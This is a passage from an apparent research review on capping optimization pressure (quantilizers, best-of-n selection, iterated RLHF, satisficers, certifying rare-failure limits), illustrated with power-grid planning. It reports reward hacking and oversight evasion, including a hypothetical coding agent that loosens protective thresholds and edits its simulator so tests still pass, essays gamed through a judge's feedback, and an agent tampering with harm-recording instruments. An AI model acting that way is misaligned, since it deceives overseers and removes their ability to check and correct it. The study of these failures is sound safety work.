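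An untuned base model may still be untrustworthy. It is an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues' argument applies to it, and its training data may include text written by heavily optimized models. A search limit measured from such a base does not count that earlier optimization.

### Limiting contact with the evaluator

Another approach is to limit what the proposer can learn about the simulator, as Bertran and colleagues did with short notes between research agents. Their bound on overfitting applies only to the model that a fresh agent rebuilds from the note, so operators who want the guarantee have to deploy that model.

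Short messages protect against lucky test scores much better than against rare flaws. Each extra bit in a message can double the risk of a flawed plan, as can each extra bit used to pick a plan from a list. If flawed plans average one in 10,000 across all the messages that developers could send, a ten-bit message can raise their share to about 10%, and a 32-token note contains hundreds of bits.

This calculation also assumes that the proposer had no prior information about the simulator. A language model trained on engineering papers may have learned that grid simulators often leave out cascading failures, in which case it can find plans that exploit the omission without receiving any message.

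Developers can go further and keep the evaluator out of training altogether by training the proposer on one simulator and selecting its plans with another. *SpecBench* illustrates the benefit of this separation. Strong and weak models both scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, and only the hidden tests revealed how much worse the weaker models' programs were. But if both simulators leave out cascading failures, training against one raises the share of plans that score too highly on the other. Developers can also optimize against the second simulator indirectly, for instance by training 50 proposers and keeping the one whose plans do best on it.

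### Looking inside the proposer

Inspection could reveal optimization that is missing from records of training and queries, but so far it has worked best when researchers knew what to look for. Bush and colleagues chose in advance the two concepts they expected the Sokoban agent to plan with. Jenner and colleagues knew the winning line in every puzzle, and kept only about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, all of which Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They explain that they would have had trouble detecting any other line Leela might have been considering. An inspector looking for an unknown flaw in a grid plan would not have this kind of knowledge in advance.

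Finding a mechanism in a network also doesn't show what the network will do. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences for certain moves can override look-ahead in Leela. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* found that tuning models to follow instructions seemed to strengthen their ability to predict the evaluator, while safety training partly suppressed reward hacking. A model that rarely cheats may still have the knowledge to do so, and a probe for that knowledge could flag models that behave well.

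Inspectors who look for signs of search can also miss search that has already finished. A proposer trained to copy the winners of best-of-1,000 selection doesn't need to compare candidates when it writes a plan, because the comparisons happened during training.

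## How do many small, individually limited decisions add up?

Optimization can also build up after training, when a system makes many decisions and a cap applies to each one separately. The grid operators run a new plan every day, so a quantilizer that limits the risk to 1 in 1,000 per plan takes that risk 365 times a year. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. How poorly they behave depends on whether each decision causes harm on its own or several must combine to cause it.

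### When harms add and when they multiply

If the harm from each plan depends only on that plan, a quantilizer multiplies the total expected harm by at most 1/q, because it multiplies the expected harm of each decision by at most 1/q, as Taylor pointed out. Over 1,000 days, the trusted source would run an average of 0.1 flawed plans, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would run at most ten times as many, an average of one. The chance of at least one flawed plan can rise from about 10% to 63%.

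This argument assumes that the trusted source stays equally safe in the situations the quantilizer creates. Engineers may write one flawed plan in 10,000 when the grid is in good order, and many more after a month of running the lines close to their limits.

Engineers also design grids so that a single mistake doesn't cause a blackout. Suppose a blackout takes five particular mistakes in five separate decisions, and the trusted source makes each one independently 1% of the time. The probability of all five is 0.01^5, or 1 in 10 billion. If the simulator ranks all five in the top tenth, the quantilizer makes each one 10% of the time, and the probability of a blackout rises to 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. The risk is 100,000 times higher even though each decision stays within its cap of ten.

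The result is still small. Harms that can happen in many ways are more worrying. If any three mistakes in 20 decisions cause a blackout, raising the mistake rate from 1% to 10% raises the risk of a blackout from 0.1% to 32%.

In general, the density ratio of a whole history (the complete sequence of decisions) is the product of the ratios at each step. With q = 0.1 and 20 decisions, it can reach 10^20. Because the logarithms of the ratios add, KL divergence adds too. Each decision contributes ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, for a total of 46 nats. This sum is exact when each step's divergence compares the optimized choice with what the source would have done from the same point. The sum was too low for BOND, which optimized the same answers over repeated training rounds.

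In an extreme example from Taylor, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute. Its trusted source does either with equal probability, so no choice can become more than twice as likely. But if another computer records a million of these trades as bits and runs them as software, the trader could write any program of that length. Quantilizing each trade separately wouldn't produce this outcome on its own, but the example shows that a cap on single steps can't limit harm that depends on the pattern of steps.

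### Capping visits to each state

*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and its actions affect which state comes next. The method caps how often the agent visits each state over the whole sequence of decisions, instead of capping each choice.

Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let σ be the trusted policy. The method looks for the policy that maximizes

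average reward − η × (largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s) over all states),

where η is the highest average hidden penalty that the operators think the trusted policy incurs. If the largest ratio is M, the new policy's average hidden penalty is at most M × η. The proof, including the worst case that reaches this limit, is the same as for a single quantilized decision, with states in place of options. The formula therefore gives the true value that the policy guarantees.

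In the five-mistake example, suppose each mistake moves the grid one level closer to a blackout, and a day without a mistake returns it to normal. Separate caps of ten allow visits to the fifth level to become 100,000 times as frequent, while setting M to ten allows them to become only ten times as frequent. The controller could make the first mistake ten times as often as the engineers do, but it would then have to be as careful as they are, because even then its visits to the second level would be at the limit.

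This policy can be found by linear programming, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state. These frequencies must add up to 1, visits to each state must match arrivals, and the agent may not enter a state that the trusted policy never visits. The linear program finds the best policy exactly, whereas Kosoy had already shown how to approximate it in polynomial time, where the work grows no faster than a power of the problem's size.

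The algorithm needs the correct transition probabilities, so an inaccurate world model undermines the guarantee. The algorithm also assumes that the hidden penalty applies to individual states. If a harm depends on earlier decisions, the state has to record them. Recording five yes-or-no facts multiplies the number of states by 32, which is manageable, but recording a million trades would take 2^1,000,000 states.

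### Repeated selection within one answer

A system can apply best-of-n many times while a language model writes a single answer. It draws several continuations a few tokens long, keeps the one with the highest score, and continues from there. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a scorer to predict the final reward from a partial answer and used it to choose continuations this way. In a test that rewarded longer answers, choosing among six continuations at a time gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50 on whole answers.

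Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence of this method is at most the number of blocks times the best-of-n formula for a single selection. Their proof separates the first block from the rest, bounds its divergence, and repeats the argument for each later block. For a reply of three blocks with six candidates each, the bound is 2.9 nats, the same as for best-of-50. But the largest density ratio is 6^3, or 216, compared with 50 for best-of-50.

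*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports these bounds for blocks of 16 tokens. The bounds imply replies of about 15 blocks. The last two columns below follow from the best-of-n formulas.

| Candidates per block | Bound on KL (nats) | Whole replies to search for the same KL | Largest density ratio over 15 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 47 | 33,000 |
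| 4 | 9.4 | 34,000 | 1 billion |
| 8 | 18.1 | 200 million | 35 trillion |
| 16 | 27.7 | 3 trillion | 10^18 |

In the bottom row, the system generates only as much text as 16 full replies. A limit of 16 candidates would therefore allow very different amounts of divergence depending on how often the system selects. The actual divergence may be lower than these bounds, but Mudgal and colleagues kept their comparisons below 10 nats because policies beyond that show clear signs of overfitting. They also found that shorter blocks, which mean more frequent selection, generally gave less improvement for the same KL divergence.

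A simple model in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows why selecting in steps requires far fewer candidates than selecting among whole sequences. A sequence has m independent symbols, and its reward is the average of their separate rewards. The number of whole sequences one has to search to raise this average by a fixed amount grows exponentially with m. If each symbol is selected separately, the number of candidates needed per symbol doesn't depend on m. For example, suppose each of 100 symbols is good half the time. Choosing the better of two candidates for each symbol makes 75% of them good on average. To get the same result by selecting among whole sequences, one would have to search a few million of them.

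### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often collect new human preferences after training a policy, update the reward model, and train again. The new data can correct errors that the policy exploited in the last round, but in each new round the policy can also exploit any errors that remain.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds in simulation. In each round, a 410-million-parameter language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model chose the better answer in each pair. Wolf and colleagues used these choices to train a new 70-million-parameter proxy, then trained the language model against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

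The results depended heavily on where each round started. When each one began from the original, lightly tuned language model, overoptimization shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero at KL divergences above about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

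When each round instead continued from the previous round's model, the divergence accumulated. The model overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarted models improved every round when trained on preference data that Wolf and colleagues had combined in the same way. Distance from the original model may not fully explain the difference, because long training also made the continuing model's answers less varied, leaving less to learn from in later rounds.

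A compromise method started each round from a model partway between the previous starting point and the trained model. It improved steadily on average but couldn't correct the runs that had overoptimized most.

Keeping the preference data from every round worked better than using only the latest data. Combining the reward models from different rounds added little at 70 million parameters but helped more at 160 million, where it nearly matched pooling all the data.

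The rounds would provably settle on a stable reward model if, among other conditions, small changes to the reward model caused only small changes in the answers. Wolf and colleagues note that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, since a slight change in reward can make a very different policy optimal.

### Feedback loops without training

Optimization can accumulate even if nobody updates a model's weights. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had a language model revise 23 college application essays over five rounds. In each round, one copy of the model judged each essay, giving comments and a score from 1 to 10, and another copy rewrote the essay in response. Human annotators then graded every version using the same criteria, with three annotators per essay. No annotator saw two versions of the same essay.

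With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both the judge's scores and the human scores kept rising. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human scores improved for the later versions it produced.

The judge's access to earlier rounds seems to have mattered, since a copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one essay at a time, without previous versions or comments, gave scores close to the human ones. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see. When both saw the same number, there was a clear gap between the judge's and human scores, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, though 23 essays are too few to show that there was no gap.

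A cap on candidates would not have prevented this, because the author wrote only one new version per round and the optimization came from the judge's comments. Pan and colleagues also describe an experiment by other researchers in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic.

### Ways to limit the total

The most direct remedy is to set a single limit for the whole task. The grid operators could draw complete 20-day sequences of plans from the trusted source, rank them by total score, and pick one at random from the top tenth. No sequence would then be more than ten times as likely as it is under the trusted source, and the risk from the five particular mistakes would be at most 1 in a billion.

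The table compares this with other ways to use a cap of ten, assuming the bell-curve scores and errors from earlier and 20 independent decisions. With the trusted source, at least one flawed plan would be run 0.2% of the time.

| Rule | Largest density ratio of a history | Highest chance of a flawed plan | Total true value, without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 for every decision | 10^20 | 2% | 24.8 |
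| q = 0.1 for the whole sequence | 10 | 2% | 5.5 |
| Equal shares, q = 0.89 for every decision | 10 | 0.22% | 3.0 |
| q = 0.1 for one decision, no optimization of the rest | 10 | 0.29% | 1.2 |

A whole-task budget gives up more of the possible gain as the task gets longer, because with m decisions its gain grows as √m, while the gain from quantilizing each decision grows as m. If the only danger is a single flawed plan, the whole-task budget provides no extra protection, since the risk is limited to 2% either way. Its smaller gain is worth accepting when harm can come from combinations of decisions.

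Drawing a new random number for each decision has much smaller drawbacks. If the planner reuses one number for every decision, each decision can still look properly quantilized, but the five mistakes could all happen together one time in 10 instead of one in 100,000. New draws prevent this, but they don't stop the simulator from ranking all five mistakes highly.

Independent evaluators can make a blackout less likely. Suppose an evaluator has a 20% chance of wrongly favouring a given mistake. If it does, the mistake happens 10% of the time, and otherwise the mistake never happens. A blackout takes all five mistakes. If one evaluator scores all five decisions and favours either all the mistakes or none, the risk of a blackout is 2 in a million. With five evaluators whose errors are independent, it is about 3 in a billion. Real evaluators are rarely so independent. Iyengar's eight judges, for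 example, passed many of the same wrong answers. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that hiding the history from an evaluator removes some shared errors, but two copies of one model would still share any errors that come from training.

Returning to the base distribution worked best in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, though it discards whatever the policy learned in earlier rounds. Resetting this way works less well for a system that acts in the world. Operators can restore the original planner in a minute, but this doesn't repair equipment that its successor wore out, and the engineers' usual plans may not be safe on a damaged grid. Kosoy's cap avoids part of this problem by limiting how often the planner reaches such states.

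### Who keeps the account?

A limit on total optimization requires someone to add up the optimization from every stage, which is difficult when several teams share a model. Mudgal and colleagues, for example, took a model that preference training had already moved about 2.5 nats from its base, then used block-by-block selection to move it another 2.5, for a total of about 5. The selection needed only 8 candidates per block, while reaching a similar result from the base model took 32. The researchers knew the total because they measured both stages. If one company had trained the model and another had added the selection, the second company could have believed it was searching less than usual.

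This kind of accounting is simple in principle with density ratios, because the limits multiply. If a developer limits the ratio to ten in training and a customer picks the best of eight outputs, the combined limit is 80. If a company then tests ten such systems and keeps the one with the best results, the limit rises to 800. To keep track of the total, the developer would have to publish its limit, and each customer would have to report theirs to the next user.

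Teams that work in parallel are harder to track. Suppose five companies each control one part of the grid with the same quantilized planner, and each makes one of the five mistakes that together cause a blackout. Each company's records would show only one mistake. The model's developer might see every plan the planner proposed but not which ones the companies ran. Shared tests raise the same problem. The privacy budget for a holdout set covers everyone's queries, and teams that exchange results can exceed it even if each stays within its own share.

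The body that runs the whole grid is best placed to keep this account, since it can see every plan in force. It couldn't estimate the rate of a 1-in-10-billion combination from past data. But if it knows which settings are risky, it can refuse any plan that would put too many of them in force at once, whichever company or planner proposed it.

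## Is there a limit that is safe, useful and possible to certify?

Whoever tracks total optimization must also decide how much to allow. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which optimizing a fixed objective with sufficient capability ends in catastrophe unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information. It also proves that a little optimization can be better than none. Neither result gives the right amount, and proving that a chosen amount is safe takes a lot of data.

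### How many bits a safe objective needs

In their model, a designer has a true reward for every outcome and gives an agent a proxy reward. Both depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent reaches it. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns exactly how its environment works. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe as an average true reward below a threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best average true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the reward. A humanoid robot with an untrained network, for example, would fall over and lie there. The lower baseline is the average true reward from fully optimizing a proxy that contains no information about the true reward. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to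 suit that goal, which would be far worse.

One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and whose proxy objective is based on outages and simulation tests. The agent reduces outages by loosening the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get any change accepted.

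A toy case shows where the required information comes from. Every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. One outcome in a million is safe, and any given environment makes one outcome in a billion attainable. Random policies are still mostly safe, because the toy case assumes they rarely achieve anything drastic. The designer wants the agent to reach a safe outcome 90% of the time.

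Now sort the outcomes at random into a billion groups, and let the environment make one of these groups attainable. The agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the top-ranked outcome has to be safe in about 90% of all the groups. With an uninformed proxy, it would be safe in one group in a million. Closing that gap takes at least

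0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.000001) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.999999) ≈ 17.5 bits

per group, or 17.5 billion bits in total.

The general theorem has the same two factors:

information in the proxy ≥ (1/A) × KL(V, W).

Here V is the safety threshold, and W is the average true reward from optimizing an uninformed proxy, plus half its standard deviation. The KL factor treats V and W as the probabilities of a yes-or-no event and measures how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. A is the chance that a capable agent could attain a given outcome, averaged over environments, for whichever outcome has the highest chance. Its reciprocal is roughly the number of safe outcomes that a contingency plan must list before one of them is attainable. (The standard deviation makes the general bound looser, at about 9.4 bits per group in the toy case.)

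### Are the assumptions realistic?

The toy total of 17.5 billion bits is about two gigabytes. Developers train language models on more text than that, although it's unclear how much of the text reveals what people want. But 17.5 billion bits is a huge amount of human feedback, since a comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, and Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons.

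Marklund and colleagues expect a much larger total for the coding agent. They treat an outcome as a complete record of future observations, which might take terabytes to specify, and suggest that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes. But the KL factor depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. It would reach a terabyte only if the share of outcomes that are safe were around 2^(−9 trillion). Safe outcomes could conceivably be that rare among all possible strings of sensor readings, since most of those are noise. However, the theorem also assumes that attainability and reward are unrelated, so safe outcomes would have to be just as rare among physically possible futures, which is hard to believe.

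The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent know in advance which outcomes have equal rewards, so A becomes the chance of attaining at least one outcome in a cluster of equally good ones. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. If a cluster's outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cluster is as hard to reach as any single outcome in it.

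The result is extremely sensitive to this argument. Suppose each cluster contains a billion outcomes that differ only in details, such as the last digit of a sensor reading, and each outcome is independently attainable with a probability of one in a billion. The agent can then reach a given cluster 63% of the time, and the total falls from 17.5 billion bits to about 28. The true figure is probably somewhere between the two. But useful clusters are hard to define. "The lights stay on" is too broad, because a capable agent could keep the lights on in ways that people would hate.

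Whether the objective is fixed in advance matters just as much. In the toy case, a designer who could wait to see which group was attainable would need 17.5 bits instead of 17.5 billion. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that designers keep updating the proxy as the agent acts, and that the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. This approach depends on the agent accepting corrections, but Maier and colleagues argue that strong optimization favours agents that resist them. The theorem also doesn't settle what happens with models that developers train for a limited time and then freeze, since these don't explicitly maximize an objective when people use them.

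### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues' second main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent with limited optimization. The agent starts with equal probability on each of the best uninformed policies, then shifts probability towards those with higher proxy rewards, subject to a KL penalty. This is the exponential reweighting described earlier, with the optimization pressure λ in place of β. For any positive number of bits, some proxy with no more information than that beats the uninformed baseline on average at some λ above zero. The only substantial condition is that some of the starting policies may turn out to be better than others.

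The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus independent random noise. A small enough η makes the information as small as one likes. As λ rises from zero, the average true reward initially increases at a rate of

η × (average variance of true reward among the starting policies),

which is positive. The noise has no effect on this rate because it is unrelated to the true reward.

The gain can be tiny. If the starting policies' true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 and η is 0.01, a λ of 0.1 adds about 0.00001 on a scale from −1 to 1. The proof also relies on a conveniently chosen proxy, whereas developers have to use the one they have. If that proxy tends to favour the worse starting policies, even slight pressure does harm, as in the three combinations in *Whether or Where?* that got worse from the start. The theorem doesn't identify the best λ, and Maier and colleagues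 argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorem also concerns only the average, which can improve while the risk of a rare disaster grows.

### Agents with modest goals

Another approach is to give the agent a goal it can fully achieve. Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that this may be unsafe if the agent can modify itself. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches its target. Becoming a maximizer is often such a plan, because a maximizer with the same goal does at least as well on average. Becoming a maximizer may also be easier than working out a detailed plan.

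In an example from a reader, Sally, a satisficer, wants an average of at least nine paperclips from a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she refuses. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine and average 8.5. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will hold out for ten, which raises her average to nine.

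Other readers objected that a satisficer that already meets its target has no reason to change, and that Sally could choose her whole strategy at the start. Armstrong replied that a satisficer that planned this way would already be behaving like a maximizer. The argument shows only that a target allows an agent to build a maximizer, not that the agent will. But a target alone, unlike a quantilizer, does not limit the probability of such a plan.

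Aspiration-based designs go further by removing the preference for higher scores. Jacobs (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction*, presents work from SatisfIA, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues' project on agents whose goals are constraints. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes the simplest version, in which the agent tries to make the expected value of some variable equal a target. With a target of 8.75 paperclips, Sally could plan to refuse the nine half the time. Turning herself into a maximizer would overshoot the target.

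This removes one reason to build a maximizer, but many plans can meet the same expected-value target. A 1% chance of 900 paperclips also has an expected value of nine, and an inaccurate simulator can score a dangerous plan as exactly on target. Jacobs describes the approach as largely complementary to quantilization, and an agent could use both.

### Setting the limit from the proxy's measured quality

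*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes calculating the limit from evidence about the proxy instead of guessing it. Developers first test the proxy on ordinary behaviour held back from training, which bounds its average error. They then choose the distribution over policies with the best guaranteed value, assuming that errors within that bound fall where they do the most damage.

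If the bound is on the average absolute error, k, the solution is a quantilizer. The guarantee given earlier (average score minus k/q) determines the best q. The table applies this to the grid example's bell-curve scores.

| Average error, k | Best q | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.019 | 2.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.0024 | 4.0 |

A better proxy therefore permits more optimization. Gillen's own version starts with a learned distribution over possible reward functions and measures how much probability that distribution assigns to the true one. The best policy is then not always a quantilizer, and it sometimes avoids the highest-scoring options because their value is too uncertain.

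Rare errors are again the weak point. If the simulator overrates one plan in 10,000 by 106 units, this adds 0.0106 to the average error, but a test on 1,000 plans would miss the overrated plans 90% of the time. Operators who measured an error of 0.001 would choose q = 0.0024 and could run a flawed plan 4% of the time. The expected loss of 4.4 units would exceed the whole guaranteed value. Gillen has since said that most of these earlier writings no longer represent Gillen's views on the difficulty of alignment, but the mathematics doesn't depend on those views.

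### Pressure to loosen the limit

Even a well-chosen limit gives up some value, and competitors may not accept the same loss. In the grid example, halving q from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the average true value by about 8%, and the company benefits every day. The change also doubles the permitted risk. But if that risk started at one in a million per plan, a company that runs one plan a day would go from an average of one disaster every 2,700 years to one every 1,400 years, and would almost certainly never see the difference in its own records.

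The same reasoning favours halving q again, especially if most of the harm from a blackout falls on customers and neighbours. Voluntary limits are therefore likely to loosen over time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could instead require a level of safety, such as a maximum number of harmful events of a given size per year. But enforcing such a rule requires companies to prove that they meet it.

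### The number of samples needed

Suppose the operators want at most a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous plan from a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The quantilizer can multiply the base rate by 100, so at most one in 100 million of the source's plans may be dangerous. If the base rate is p, the chance of finding no dangerous plan among N independent samples is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np). For 95% confidence, this has to be 5% or less, so

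N ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

The operators therefore need to inspect about 300 million sampled plans and find all of them harmless. If engineers spent an hour on each plan, the inspection would take about 150,000 working years. If one of the plans turned out to be dangerous, the operators would need about 470 million samples.

| q | Highest acceptable base rate | Harmless samples needed | Average true value, without the flaw |
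|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in a million | 3 million | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1.24 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 1.88 |
| 0.001 | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 2.38 |

Each tenfold reduction in q requires ten times as many samples but brings a smaller improvement. These figures also cover only one decision. To keep the risk from a year of daily plans below one in a million, the operators would need about 110 billion samples at q = 0.01.

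The samples must also represent the conditions in which the system will operate. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, which suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles. (A car with exactly that failure rate would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without an intervention, so 95% confidence requires three million miles without one.) The estimate could become invalid if people began to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars.

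### Using knowledge of how failures happen

Engineers can certify that a failure is rare with far fewer tests if they understand what causes it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory. A standard tool, the fault tree, breaks a disaster into the smaller failures that must occur together to cause it. If a blackout requires two independent protections to fail, and each fails one time in 10,000, both will fail together one time in 100 million. Testing each protection 30,000 times would then replace the 300 million samples, with slightly lower overall confidence.

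This saving depends entirely on the two protections failing independently. If 1% of the first protection's failures also disable the second, the combined rate is about one in a million, 100 times too high. Testing the two protections separately would not reveal this overlap.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general way to use such knowledge. If one of several theories of the world is correct, the true risk of an action can't be higher than the highest risk that any of them predicts, even if nobody knows which theory is correct.

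In the formal version, each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates as data arrive. The method ranks the theories by their current probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk predicted by any remaining theory is never below the true risk.

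The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's probability, which never rises on average as data arrive. A positive quantity with this property has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability always stays above α. In that case the true theory always qualifies, because the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1. The data don't have to be independent, which is useful when an agent's actions affect what it observes.

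This can limit the risk of an action that nobody has tried, but it requires a good prior. Suppose a rival theory starts with the same probability as the true one and differs only in predicting that one plan in 100 million is dangerous. With α at 0.00005, operators would have to see about a billion harmless plans to eliminate the rival. To certify a plan sooner, they need a reason to give such theories very little probability from the start, such as knowledge of how grids fail. The guarantee also fails if the prior gives the true theory no probability.

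Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simple game with ten actions and 1,024 possible reward rules, where an unusually high reward causes an explosion. A 95% guarantee would require α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the safety check blocked nearly every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the check blocked few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed much like a check based on the average prediction of all the theories.

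In realistic settings, a neural network would probably have to estimate the bound, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit the network's errors. The agent might also tamper with the instruments that record harm. A theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when the instruments record it fit the data equally well until the instruments fail. With a small enough α, the check would probably keep both theories, so it could block the agent's first attempt at tampering.

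### Calibrating a new policy against a safe one

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit directly from records of harm. The method needs a safe policy whose risk is already acceptable, data from that policy, and an optimized policy. It combines the two policies with the accept-or-redraw rule described earlier for trained proposers, using β as the cap. As β increases, the combined policy moves from the safe policy to the optimized one.

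To estimate the harm at each β, the method gives more weight to records of options that the combined policy would choose more often. It also adds an imaginary record with the largest possible weight and the worst possible harm. It then increases β step by step and stops before the estimate exceeds the operators' risk limit. The imaginary record and the step-by-step search allow for the possibility that the data understate a policy's risk. Estimating the risk of every candidate policy and choosing the most ambitious one that looks safe would favour candidates whose risk is understated.

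The method worked well with fairly loose limits. On three prediction tasks where a model chose its own training examples, the method kept the rate of forbidden choices within a 20% limit and in some cases made the model more accurate. In simulated protein design, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals soon broke the rules for valid sequences. Limits somewhat above 60% slightly improved the best designs, probably because the policy wasted fewer attempts.

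Very strict limits again require very large samples. Suppose the imaginary record has a weight of 100 and the n real records have an average weight of 1. Even if none of the real records shows harm, the estimated risk is 100/(n + 100). Reducing this to 20% takes 400 records, but reducing it to one in a million takes about 100 million.

The guarantee also includes an error term that depends on how much β would change if one record were different. For a one-in-a-million limit, the average relative change would have to be around one in a million or less. Prinster and colleagues prove the guarantee for exact weights, which require too much computation, so their experiments use approximations. The guarantee covers only the average over situations and datasets, so a particular plan could be much riskier.

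This approach would suit the grid operators' frequent, minor problems, such as plans that an engineer has to correct before use. A few hundred records could support a useful limit on those. Against blackouts, the operators would still have to rely mainly on protections whose failures they understand.
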